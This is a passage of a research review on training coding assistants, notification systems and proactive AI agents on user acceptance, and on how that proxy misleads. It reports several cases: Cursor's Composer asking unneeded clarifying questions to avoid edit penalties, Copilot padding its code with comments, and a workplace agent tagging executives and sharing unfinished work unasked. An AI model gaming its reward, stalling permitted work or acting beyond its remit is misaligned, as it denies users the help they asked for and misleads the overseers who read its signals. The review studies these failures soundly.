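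It doesn't show whether people finished their work sooner or wrote better code. The accepted suggestions might have become shorter, or people might have deleted more of them a minute later, without changing either figure. Jackson and colleagues don't report the length of accepted suggestions or what happened to them afterward.

De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains cite research in which acceptance rates correlated strongly with how productive developers felt. They also cite a trial of early-2025 AI tools by Becker and others, in which experienced developers believed the tools made them about 20% faster but took about 20% longer. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason not to use acceptance or satisfaction to measure time saved.

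### Why acceptance favours fragments

A filter trained on acceptance can cause drift in timing by hiding suggestions that would have helped or showing ones that people accept but gain little from. Training the model that writes the suggestions can also cause drift in content, toward suggestions that people accept more readily but gain less from. The two can overlap, because a filter that hides long suggestions more often than short ones also changes the mix of content people see.

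Mozannar and colleagues tested whether the content of suggestions would drift, using 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off after every token (a word or part of a word), producing candidates that ranged from a single token to the complete solution. A model trained on Copilot users' responses then picked the candidate it predicted people would be most likely to accept. Every candidate came from a correct solution, so ideally the model would have picked the complete one.

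When the model had only a description of the problem, its picks were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it also had at least the first line of the solution, it picked something from the first fifth of the remaining code on more than 60 of the 164 problems, and it picked the first token on at least 40. This makes sense if the goal is acceptance, because the first word of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion.

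The experiment is limited because the model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may already have been short, and because nobody offered the fragments to real programmers. GitHub nevertheless came to share the concern. According to its 2025 publication *The road to better completions*, the company had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions", which was not what developers said they needed. GitHub doesn't say how far Copilot had moved in that direction.

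### Counting the code that stays

GitHub's main remedy was to count the characters that people accept and keep. It also tracks how quickly and how often suggestions appear, among other measures. Its 2025 model increased both the number of accepted and retained characters, by 20%, and the acceptance rate, by 12%.

Rewarding longer suggestions led an early version of the new model to pad its code with comments. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

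Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, give the fullest recent account of how retained work can reveal a loss that acceptance misses. They count the characters that each user accepts and hasn't reverted after 30 seconds and again after five minutes. In one randomised experiment, they replaced two of Copilot's models with a single new one:

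| Change with the new model | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions per user | +3% | −5% to +10% |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13% | −21% to −6% |
| Characters retained after five minutes | −12% | −19% to −4% |
| Dismissed suggestions per user | +12% | 0% to +24% |

Developers accepted about as many suggestions as before but ended up with less code from them. Gong and colleagues had seen a similar loss in earlier experiments and suspected that developers were accepting some suggestions that looked promising but were too short or incomplete, then rewriting them. They had already trained the model on longer examples and added an automatic grader that rejected half-finished code, but with several later versions, developers still kept fewer characters of suggested code.

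In a separate experiment, the team also changed how the editor requested and displayed the new model's suggestions. Retained characters fell by only about 3%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The acceptance rate can also fail to show a gain. In a live test described in *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a new code-editing model increased the number of accepted lines per user by 9.6%, while the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

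Retained code is a better reward than accepted code, but it is still a proxy for finished work. It measures volume, so a model can raise it by writing more, even if people keep the same fraction. It also omits the value of a suggestion that someone rejects after taking an idea from it, and it can count code that was kept because nobody read it carefully. Five minutes is long enough for a developer to notice a wrong variable name, but a design mistake may surface weeks later. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains point to studies of code repositories that link AI-assisted work with more duplicated code and more frequent rewriting.

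### A coding agent that asked instead of editing

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, carries out whole tasks, such as changing several files to fix a bug. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was training Composer on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower the reward. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if left unchecked.

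Composer's developers noticed the change because they were monitoring how often it edited code, and they altered the reward to stabilise that rate. The reward could not have revealed the problem, because avoiding penalties increased it. Users would have noticed eventually, but an occasional unnecessary question is easy to mistake for caution.

The episode is clear evidence that training on users' responses can change when a deployed assistant acts and when it asks. It doesn't show Composer timing its actions for moments when acceptance is easy to get. It resembles Tab's reward of zero for making no suggestion, since both systems have an option that is never penalised. A designer who penalises bad interruptions therefore has to check what the system does instead, and whether that harms the user in ways the reward doesn't measure.

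Jackson and colleagues also report that edits from the version of Composer trained on users' responses stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and that users sent it 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are closer to what users want than a count of accepted edits, but the gains came from the training as a whole, so it's unclear how much correcting the questions helped.

### When the programmer wants to learn

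For a student, finishing the program is only part of the goal. A suggestion that saves a professional a minute may deprive a student of the practice the exercise was meant to give.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built Clover, a completion tool that resembles Copilot but suggests one line at a time. They gave it to students in a first-year programming course, who had an hour to solve one problem, and analysed data from 55 of them. Clover occasionally showed a deliberately misleading suggestion, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. The researchers called these suggestions *attention checks*, and a student who accepted one failed the check. The students didn't know about the checks in advance.

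Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed a larger share of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73. An assistant rewarded for acceptance would have scored highest with these students.

The correlation partly follows from how the study defined its measures. Failing a check means accepting a suggestion, and Clover counted the checks in each student's acceptance rate. A student who pressed Tab every time would accept every suggestion and fail every check. The result shows that many students with high acceptance rates weren't filtering out bad suggestions, but it can't show that accepting suggestions made them less attentive.

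The study also doesn't show how much the students learned, because it didn't test them later without the tool. Acceptance was almost unrelated to how many of the program's tests a student passed (a correlation of −0.10). Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks but did not pass more tests.

In Clover's logs, students accepted an average of 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, and accepted another 17.7 that they immediately edited. If only Tab presses were counted, all of these would be recorded as successes. Some of the edits may have reflected careful thought, and others may have been repairs to code that the student shouldn't have accepted.

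Even asking students what they prefer may not settle which design serves them best. In *Scaffolding Autocomplete* (2026), students performed better when a tool showed one suggestion than when it showed several. Yet 68% preferred several, because having to choose made them slow down and think. If their goal was to learn, they may have been right to prefer the version they did worse with.

### The case for fewer, better-accepted suggestions

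Raising the acceptance rate can still be worthwhile, because a rejected suggestion takes time to read and can break a programmer's concentration. The best evidence that assistants can safely reduce these interruptions comes from changing only the timing of suggestions.

Copilot's editor sometimes repeated a suggestion in a different form after the user had ignored it. Gong and colleagues turned this off for a random group of users without changing the underlying model. Dismissals fell by 22%. Accepted suggestions fell by an estimated 1.5% and retained characters rose by 1% to 2%, but these small changes could be due to chance. The interval for accepted suggestions includes a drop of up to about 7%, so the experiment can't rule out a real decrease. Even so, people probably want a system to stop repeating suggestions they have ignored.

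Copilot's editor waits 200 milliseconds before showing a suggestion it has already prepared, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. The team tested removing the delay, detected no change in acceptances, dismissals or retained characters, and kept the delay.

Acceptance also becomes a better guide to timing when designers combine it with other evidence of what people want. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) trained a filter to recognise moments when developers accepted an automatic suggestion or requested one with a keyboard shortcut. They counted a request as a good moment even if the developer then rejected the result. The request is evidence that the timing was right even if the code was bad, and a filter trained only on acceptance would learn to withhold suggestions at such moments.

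In a two-week trial with 34 developers, De Moor and colleagues' best filter blocked about a third of requests, and the recorded acceptance rate was 1.44%, against 1.42% with no filter. Some other filters lowered acceptance, one by more than half, so a filter may not improve even the measure it targets. The researchers also warn that getting code whenever they ask for it may not be what developers need in the long run.

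The right number of suggestions probably differs between people. Gong and colleagues surveyed about 200 of the most active users in the company's internal test of the new model. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no change in quality and three noticed an improvement. Sixteen described problems or changes they wanted, and six of them complained about friction, such as suggestions that appeared while they were typing or intercepted the Tab key. If a programmer presses Tab for another purpose and a suggestion intercepts it, the log may record an acceptance the programmer didn't intend.

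The Copilot team is adding a way for the model to follow each developer's preferences for the frequency and size of its suggestions. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains argue that most people will expect a tool to adapt without any settings. If they are right, the reward the makers choose for the default will determine how often most programmers are interrupted.

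## Push notifications and personal assistants in everyday use

A push notification can reach people on the bus or at dinner, while a coding assistant interrupts people who already have the program open. The sender of a notification usually learns only whether people opened it, came back to the app or turned notifications off. Engineers at several large platforms have published the rewards they use to train their notification systems and the results of live tests on large numbers of people, but makers of the new personal assistants have published much less.

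### Duolingo's daily reminder

Duolingo, a language-learning app, reminds people to practise every day. It used to pick the wording at random from a pool of messages. In 2020, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles of Duolingo published a bandit algorithm they had built to choose the message. According to Duolingo's blog, the algorithm's reward is a completed lesson.

Some Duolingo learners, especially those with long streaks of daily practice, finish a lesson whatever the app sends them. A message that only learners with long streaks can receive would therefore look more effective than it is. Duolingo's engineers corrected for this by comparing each message only with others sent to the same type of learner, using about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period. Because they compared reminders only with each other, the results show which wording works best but not how many lessons the reminders add.

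The same data confirmed that a new message is especially persuasive and that its novelty wears off. An ordinary bandit would find the best message and send it over and over. Duolingo's version demotes a message that the learner has seen recently, then lets the demotion fade along the forgetting curve that the company uses to model how people forget words. On a curve of this kind, the penalty halves at regular intervals:

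adjusted score = usual score − penalty × 0.5^(days since last sent / half-life)

Suppose message A usually produces three more lessons per hundred reminders than the average message, and message B produces two more. Sending a message lowers its score by two lessons, and this penalty halves every ten days. The day after sending A, the app scores it at 1.1, so it sends B, provided the learner hasn't seen B lately. A's score returns to 2 ten days after it was sent.

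This addresses habituation but not fatigue, because the algorithm chooses which message to send and leaves the daily schedule alone.

Completing a lesson is much closer to a learner's stated goal than tapping a notification. But Duolingo jokes that most people who swiped a reminder away "probably felt a bit guilty", and the bandit receives the same reward for a lesson done out of guilt, or to save a streak, as for one done out of interest. In Yancey and Settles's live test, the bandit raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new learners by 2%. Both figures measure continued use, not how much of the language anyone learned.

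### Twitter's model of ignored notifications

In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a system at Twitter that decided whether to send each user the best available tweet. If the system had been rewarded only for immediate opens, withholding a notification would never have increased its reward, so the team maximised future opens, giving less weight to later ones. They say this isn't the true objective either, because people can open a notification and get nothing from it.

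They predicted whether a person would open the next notification from that person's *streak*, the number of notifications in a row the person had opened or ignored. People on a run of ignored notifications were less likely than usual to open the next one. Irrelevant tweets may have led them to stop looking. Or they may ignore everything on weekdays and open everything at weekends, in which case sending fewer notifications on weekdays would gain nothing.

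O'Brien and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations using the logs, so they added a number, κ, for the share of the pattern they assumed was causal. For example, if people open notifications half as often as usual after a certain run of ignored ones, and κ is 0.2, then in the model the run itself lowers the open rate by a tenth. They then tried several values of κ on real users.

In this model, sending nothing leaves the streak unchanged, so a week without notifications does not restore a weary user's interest. It only spares the user tweets that they would probably ignore. In HeartSteps, by contrast, the dosage falls with each day without notifications.

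The live test lasted 33 days. The comparison group had an older rule, which sent a tweet if its predicted chance of being opened passed a fixed threshold. The table below shows four of the six policies tested against that rule. Total opens is the product of the first two columns.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, with a daily limit two higher | +25.0% | −15.5% | +5.6% | +0.50% |
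| Send everything, with the usual limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2, with a daily limit two higher | −5.8% | +8.0% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4, with the usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.5% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues favour the third policy, which beat the old rule on every measure while sending fewer notifications. That seems a fair choice, but it depended on how they weighed the measures. The policy with the most daily users after 33 days sent everything and raised the limit, and the policy with the highest open rate lost users.

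The count of daily users depends partly on opens, because anyone who opens a notification counts as an active user that day. The team also tracked the share of people who keep notifications switched on. None of the policies changed it detectably, but people switch notifications off so rarely that a month may be too short to see a difference. All the measures reported in the test concern use of Twitter or its notifications, not wellbeing.

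### LinkedIn's queue

LinkedIn puts notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary, in a queue for each user and decides every few hours whether to send the top one.

Its earlier rule, which Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, was already a form of uplift modelling. It sent a notification if

(chance of a visit if sent − chance of a visit if not sent) / chance of a visit if not sent > threshold

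Suppose a notification raises one person's chance of visiting from 10% to 12% and another's from 50% to 52%. Both gain two percentage points, but the relative gain is 20% for the first person and 4% for the second, so with a threshold of 10% relative gain, only the first gets the message. Engineers had to set the threshold by hand, using live tests that typically took one to three weeks.

The replacement learned from a week of partly randomised decisions. It was rewarded when a user visited the site before the next decision, with later visits counting for less. In a one-week test against the earlier rule, sessions on LinkedIn rose by 0.30% while notifications fell by 3.49%. The click rate rose by 4.53%, and people unfollowed 4.37% fewer notification sources.

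Unfollows fell by 4.37%, but notifications also fell by 3.49%, so the number of unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in unfollows mainly to the lower volume. The test is therefore decent evidence that LinkedIn could send fewer notifications without losing visits, but weak evidence that the remaining ones arrived at moments people liked better.

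*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can send a push notification, add a badge to the app's icon or do nothing. It is rewarded for predicted clicks and actual visits, and penalized for notification volume. Compared with the previous learned system, it raised sessions by 0.72% and cut volume by 1.68%, with no detectable change in the click rate. Operators can also set a higher target for clicks, and in a series of live tests the click rate rose each time they raised the target.

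Ocejo and colleagues say that the system minimises "user fatigue", but the live results they report are sessions, volume and clicks. Sending fewer notifications probably tires people less, though nobody asked the users about it. These tests also ran for a week each.

### What counts as a cost

Most of these systems now include some charge for annoying people. How large it is matters as much as whether it exists.

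*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that sends notifications for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, which has over a billion users. Older systems checked each user at fixed intervals, but this one decides when to check a user again as well as whether to send a notification. It sends nothing for some minutes after each notification or after a user opens the app unprompted.

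The reward is 1 when an inactive user becomes active, and any later notifications that day add nothing. The penalty when a user turns notifications off is λ, a weight that operators can adjust at any time. During training, λ varies between 0 and 1. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, losing permission to notify someone therefore never counts for more than gaining one day's visit, although the person may stay unreachable for months.

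In live tests the system still did better than its predecessor on both counts, raising active days by 0.28% and lowering the rate at which users switched notifications off by 1.9%. For someone who uses Douyin on 20 days a month, the rise in active days amounts to one extra day about every year and a half. Across a billion such people, it would add about 56 million days of use a month, which explains why a company would build the system even though no single user could notice the gain.

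Instagram used to judge notifications for a daily digest of stories by the predicted chance that someone would click (Meta, 2022). Its engineers then targeted the people and notifications for which sending made the most difference. Meta reports that this substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement. Many of the clicks had been coming from people who would have used Instagram anyway, known in uplift modelling as "sure things".

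A notification system can measure more than clicks without measuring what the user wants. Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform, added data on what people watched to a system that had learned only from clicks. According to *HGenPush* (2026), people then played videos opened from notifications for 0.43% longer. Viewing data guards against misleading headlines, but it still measures only how much people use the app.

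### Fewer notifications, a year later

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about changes that look bad after a week but good after a year. In one example, a Facebook experiment that ran for more than a year, some people received only the notifications that Facebook judged relevant. They spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group at first, but more after a year.

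A team that stopped the test early would have concluded that the extra notifications were worth sending. One plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to notifications once most of them are worth reading, as O'Brien and colleagues also suspected at Twitter. The experiment changed which notifications people received as well as how many, so it doesn't isolate the effect of volume, and it provides little evidence about the time of day.

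Pinterest tested badges, the small numbers on an app's icon, for over a year. They raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but by only 2.5% in the long run. A short test would therefore have overstated the long-run effect nearly threefold.

The experts agreed that reversals like Facebook's, in which a short-run gain becomes a long-run loss or the reverse, are rare, and that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including the quality or relevance of content. Three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, its watch time was down 0.5%, but by three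 months it was up.

Notifications are plausibly among the exceptions, since the harm from an irrelevant one comes later. The size of an effect can also change long after a typical test ends. The experts estimated that a change to content ranking on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users. If notifications behave similarly and the effect builds up along a smooth curve, LinkedIn's one-week tests would have measured about 15% of the eventual effect and Twitter's 33-day test about half.

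These findings don't show whether people were better off, because the outcome that reversed at Facebook was time spent on Facebook. People may have used it longer because the notifications had become more useful, or because they had more reason to open an app they would rather have left alone. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, either produces the same rise in use. Sigerson and colleagues say openly that they aim to predict the long-term business outcomes that platforms care about.

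Advice to designers has the same gap. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends tracking complaints, muting and opt-outs, and stopping if any of them exceeds its limit, which is stricter than applying a small penalty. It also recommends "long-horizon health metrics", which measure the health of the user base: retention after 7 and 30 days, fatigue, survival of user groups and whether returning users stay.

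### What Facebook says it predicts

Meta partially describes how Facebook chooses notifications in *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a page updated in March 2025. According to the page, the system predicts how likely someone is to click a notification, open the app after receiving it, react to the content or turn push notifications off. It scores the candidates, decides which to show inside Facebook, and then separately decides which to push to the phone.

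The system also predicts "how likely is it that you want to receive this notification", which sounds like the measure this field lacks. Meta lists its inputs as how often the person has clicked notifications of that type, what device they use, and how long it has been since they were active or looked at their notifications. Meta may use clicks to help predict how people would answer a survey question about what they want, or it may count a click itself as wanting the notification. Meta doesn't specify which on the page, or give the weights for combining the predictions, so readers can't tell from it how far Facebook's timing favours acceptance.

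Users can turn types of notification on or off, choose whether they arrive as push notifications, and unfollow particular people, pages or groups. The page doesn't mention a way for users to set which hours suit them or what they want notifications to help them do.

### Assistants that write first

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced that ChatGPT can now "start the conversation." Pulse researches topics for the user and presents the results as a set of updates. It draws on past chats, feedback and any apps the user has connected. OpenAI first released it as a preview to Pro subscribers.

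Pulse's updates are triggered mostly by time of day. It does its research at night and delivers the updates the next day, according to an OpenAI statement that VentureBeat quotes, so at launch it had few timing decisions to learn. If Pulse did come to favour whatever people readily open, its topics would change first, much as Copilot's suggestions could drift towards short fragments.

Users can tell Pulse what they want to see and rate each update with a thumbs up or down. According to OpenAI's help page, they can also view and delete their feedback history. Pulse reads Gmail and Google Calendar in the background only if the user opts in. With calendar access, it might draft a meeting agenda or suggest a birthday present.

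These controls are better than a mute button because users can describe what would be useful. A thumbs up also comes after the person has seen the update, so it is closer to a considered judgment than opening the update is. But the ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and someone who found the whole briefing tiresome may stop looking at it instead.

OpenAI hasn't said in these documents what reward, if any, it uses to train Pulse. Datamation's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Pulse for Proactive Updates* quotes the company as saying that Pulse "remembers your feedback for next time and improves as it learns from real use". That could describe anything from a stored note that the user dislikes football to a model trained on which updates people open, so it isn't evidence either way about whether OpenAI tunes Pulse for acceptance.

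Other companies have chosen different triggers. Google's CC, an experiment launched in December 2025, emails a morning briefing based on the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive. In July 2025 Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages from chatbots that people build in its AI Studio. A chatbot could send a follow-up only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it had to stop if the person didn't reply to the first one.

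Meta treats silence as a refusal, so people don't get a second unwanted message. Its rule also selects the heaviest users, who are the most likely to answer and may least need another conversation. Neither point is evidence of how Meta trains the models that write the messages. The follow-ups also don't necessarily resemble the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, since an unprompted message doesn't have to pressure anyone to stay.

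### No agreed outcome for a general assistant

If OpenAI wanted to train an assistant to time its messages by how much they help users instead of whether users open them, it isn't obvious what it should measure. A walking app can count the steps a user takes in the half hour after a message. But an assistant may remind one person about a birthday, warn another about a calendar clash and send a third an article on pottery, and no single short-term number measures the benefit of all three.

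Tao An's *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of always-on assistants such as those in smart glasses, argues that the field is held back by the lack of a shared, validated reward for training systems to decide when to speak. Mobile health systems can learn timing by randomising prompts at decision points and measuring their effect on a validated proximal outcome, but open-ended assistance has no such outcome.

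Some of the outcomes used in health are not fully validated. In the trial by Golbus and colleagues, the increase in walking brought no additional fall in blood pressure. The researchers could discover this because they had agreed in advance what to measure. By contrast, when a user dismisses an assistant's restaurant suggestion, there may be no later event that shows whether making it was a mistake.

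An also finds that two bodies of research rarely cite each other. Work on interruptions between 1999 and 2017, including Horvitz's, carefully measured the disruption they cause, but the software of the time could not give much help. The AI agents of 2024 to 2026 can help, but their designers have rediscovered the drawbacks of interrupting piecemeal, with one team penalizing false alarms, another mental load and another computing. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interrupting. In a first check on 131.5 hours of labelled material, its scores distinguished between timing policies. It is still unclear whether people wearing the glasses would be happier with a policy that scored better.

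Two other projects try to define the missing quantity. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that should step in only if its help is both needed and likely to be accepted. The first condition is important because Omar's 21:00 prompt would pass a test of acceptance alone, even though he is unlikely to need a suggestion he won't act on. The remaining difficulty is deciding who judges the need.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) presents a benchmark for group chats that keeps the AI's contribution the same, varies only when it arrives, and compares the timing with participants' own judgements. Earlier benchmarks usually mark one moment as the correct time to speak, often in an invented conversation. The new method isolates timing better than most of the live tests at social networks, which also changed the number of messages. However, it measures what people think of the timing, not whether the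 contribution helped them.

### Legal limits

The law has so far regulated the hours of notifications more directly than the rewards behind them, and mainly for children.

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms with "addictive feeds" from notifying minors without a parent's consent between midnight and 6 a.m., and between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year. A federal judge blocked the notification limits on 31 December 2024 but let much of the rest of the act stand. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a similar ban between midnight and 6 a.m. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025.

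Both acts target social media feeds, so they may not cover a walking app or a general assistant. A quiet period would stop the worst-timed messages, those sent while a teenager is asleep, but a system tuned for acceptance could still choose the moments in the other 18 hours when the user is most likely to agree.

The European Union's AI Act addresses design more directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or hardship. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

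Every part of that test has to be met. A companion app that plays on a lonely user's guilt might meet it if the harm were serious enough. An app that has learned to prompt Omar at 21:00 almost certainly doesn't, because nobody has deceived him and the harm is a few missed walks.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers fewer services, but a violation doesn't require significant harm. The act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the act recommend keeping push notifications off by default, and off during sleeping hours.

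Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. These reminders must appear at least every three hours during a continued conversation.

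## What users say on reflection

Studies that ask people about prompts afterwards come closest to measuring what they want on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines *reflective endorsement* as how much people still support a course of events when they look back on it from the end. They judge it by the preferences they hold by then. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, the assistant left Alice content with fast food, so that outcome would pass the test.

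### Wanting a push and resenting it

For *Opportunities and Challenges for Smartphone Applications in Supporting Health Behavior Change* (2013), Dennison, Morrison and colleagues held four focus groups with 19 students and junior staff at a British university. Participants discussed health apps they had used and looked at pictures of possible features, including prompts triggered by location or mood. Several complained of apps "nagging" or "harassing" them, and said they had stopped using an app because of it. But several wanted reminders. One participant thought a prompt to go outside, sent while she was watching television on a sunny day, would be all she needed.

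A participant called Ellie held both views. She said, "I think I need pushing into doing anything", and that she responded well to little prompts, but she also said, "If I wanted to hear from the app, I'd go into the app". These are compatible, because someone can want a push in general and dislike most of the pushes she gets. But a timing policy would prompt her regularly if it were based on the first statement and never if it were based on the second.

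Another participant, Isabella, worried that a healthy-eating prompt near a fast-food restaurant would draw her attention to food she hadn't noticed. She preferred the idea of a prompt to walk faster when she was already walking, but HeartSteps is designed to send nothing then.

Participants complained about nagging they had experienced, but their reactions to location and mood prompts were predictions based on pictures. Most participants also saw no pressing need to change their habits and thought prompts would be more useful to people already committed to a change.

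*Oops, Not Now* (2026) found similar complaints among ten players of a game with an AI helper. Four objected to its unprompted interruptions, but rarely to the advice itself. Several liked the explanations they had asked for. One said the helper commented on every change before the player had finished making changes. A system that treated such refusals as a rejection of its advice would change the advice when the problem was the timing.

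### When the app is compulsory

Many Chinese universities require students to go running and record their runs with a sports app. Guo (2024), in *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, surveyed 449 first- and second-year students at one of these universities. Guo measured perceived threat to freedom and, as in laboratory studies, treated reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts.

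Among students, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived threat went with an increase of 0.54 in reported reactance, after allowing for how much they resented restrictions in general. Perceived threat was more closely associated with having to give up other activities (0.46) than with having to make an extra effort (0.20). If the same applies to prompts, Ruth's 20:15 message is a problem more because a walk would use up her only free half hour than because walking is tiring.

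Reactance was more strongly associated with a poor opinion of the running scheme (−0.63) than with a weaker intention to run (−0.39). Guo didn't observe how much anyone ran, but students had to run regardless of how they felt, so the app would have recorded runs by angry students as well as willing ones. Guo also cites reports of students hiring others to do their runs, which a log would also count as successes.

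The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that the perceived threat caused the reactance. Some of the "negative thoughts" were ordinary complaints, for example that the university had too few exercise facilities. A compulsory run also restricts freedom far more than a notification people can swipe away, so these associations may not be the same size for voluntary apps.

### An AI teammate at work

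*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent that Google researchers developed for workplace teams. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company added it to their group chats, documents and bug trackers. It answered questions, but it could also send messages, comment on documents, report bugs and schedule meetings without being asked.

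The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were programme managers, research scientists and a product manager. Four had used the agent for five months, and eight for a month or less. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the interviewers had no part in building the agent.

Several kinds of unprompted message damaged trust. The agent filled documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between successive versions, and developers lost part of a morning dealing with the alerts. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It shared a link to an unfinished poster before its maker wanted anyone to see it. It also privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke, and one interviewee felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid such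 complaints. That interviewee had started ignoring the agent early on, after learning "not to trust it".

Users welcomed other unprompted messages. The agent asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It told one user privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan. It also found a bug in a way that another user thought no human would have tried.

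Suggestions to hold a meeting had both effects. One participant appreciated the agent's suggestion to move a long chat exchange into a meeting. In another team, the agent offered to arrange a meeting during a lively debate that people were happy to continue in the chat. A count of messages can't show whether a discussion is stuck or going well. Another participant pointed out that anyone who doesn't want the meeting has to turn down a colleague. Some people would presumably accept out of politeness, and their acceptance would be logged as a success even if nobody wanted the meeting.

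The agent also affected people who never responded to it, in ways that wouldn't be recorded as refusals. One participant found that when the agent reacted to a request for help in a group chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem. Others moved sensitive conversations to chats the agent couldn't read.

Qadri and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's unprompted actions at first and allowing more as it earns trust. They also want teams to decide whether to adopt an agent and how it should behave, with clear rules about who is responsible for its actions. Software should mark what the agent has done and make it easy to undo.

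The study didn't test these recommendations, and its findings suggest that some will be difficult to apply. Every team member had signed a consent agreement, and the agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list. Even so, one participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. Participants also found the agent very good at some tasks and very bad at others, so its skill at debugging didn't justify letting it comment on jokes. Teams may need to decide separately whether to trust it with each kind of message. They also need a way to judge whether it has earned that trust, and counting accepted messages would reward it for meetings people agreed to out of politeness.

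### Opening a suggestion and valuing it

A few studies compare people's behavior with what they said about it later. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day study of unprompted code-quality suggestions in a JetBrains programming tool. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions offered just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work). When suggestions came after they had declined an AI edit, they opened only 31% and actively dismissed 62%.

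In a survey afterwards, only 27% of the 15 developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the tool had summarised the changes instead of reviewing them. Opening a suggestion was therefore better evidence that the moment was convenient than that the suggestion was good. However, 66% thought the tool helped them finish tasks faster. The survey didn't cover each moment separately, so it's unclear whether suggestions after a commit were also the most useful. Developers opened suggestions at a stable rate over the five days, but the number of active users fell from 18 to eight, so the later figures mostly describe people who chose to keep using the tool.

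Ignoring a suggestion is just as ambiguous. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, 16 writers spent a week with AI helpers whose timing rules they had set themselves. They used some suggestions to find ideas or check their own work, but often ignored others to keep their concentration, even though they had asked for help at such moments.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared people's acceptance of AI suggestions during a gratitude-writing exercise with the benefit the exercise was meant to bring. Among the 199 people who received at least one suggestion, those who accepted a larger share rated the experience more highly but felt less ownership of the writing and less control over it. The researchers found no evidence that they gained more in short-term wellbeing. This doesn't show that accepting suggestions reduced anyone's sense of control, because people who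 found the writing difficult may have accepted more help. But a designer who tracked only acceptance and satisfaction would have missed the lower sense of control.

### Can acceptance reveal reactance?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary school pupils in China about an AI maths tutor that would decide when to help by using data on how they were working. About 61% found the idea mostly or completely acceptable. The researchers then tested whether four ratings predicted how acceptable each pupil found it.

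Pupils who expected the tutor to adapt to them were the most likely to find it acceptable. Those who expected it to be helpful were also more likely to find it acceptable, while those who expected it to be annoying were less likely to. Autonomy ratings had no clear association with acceptance once the other three ratings were taken into account.

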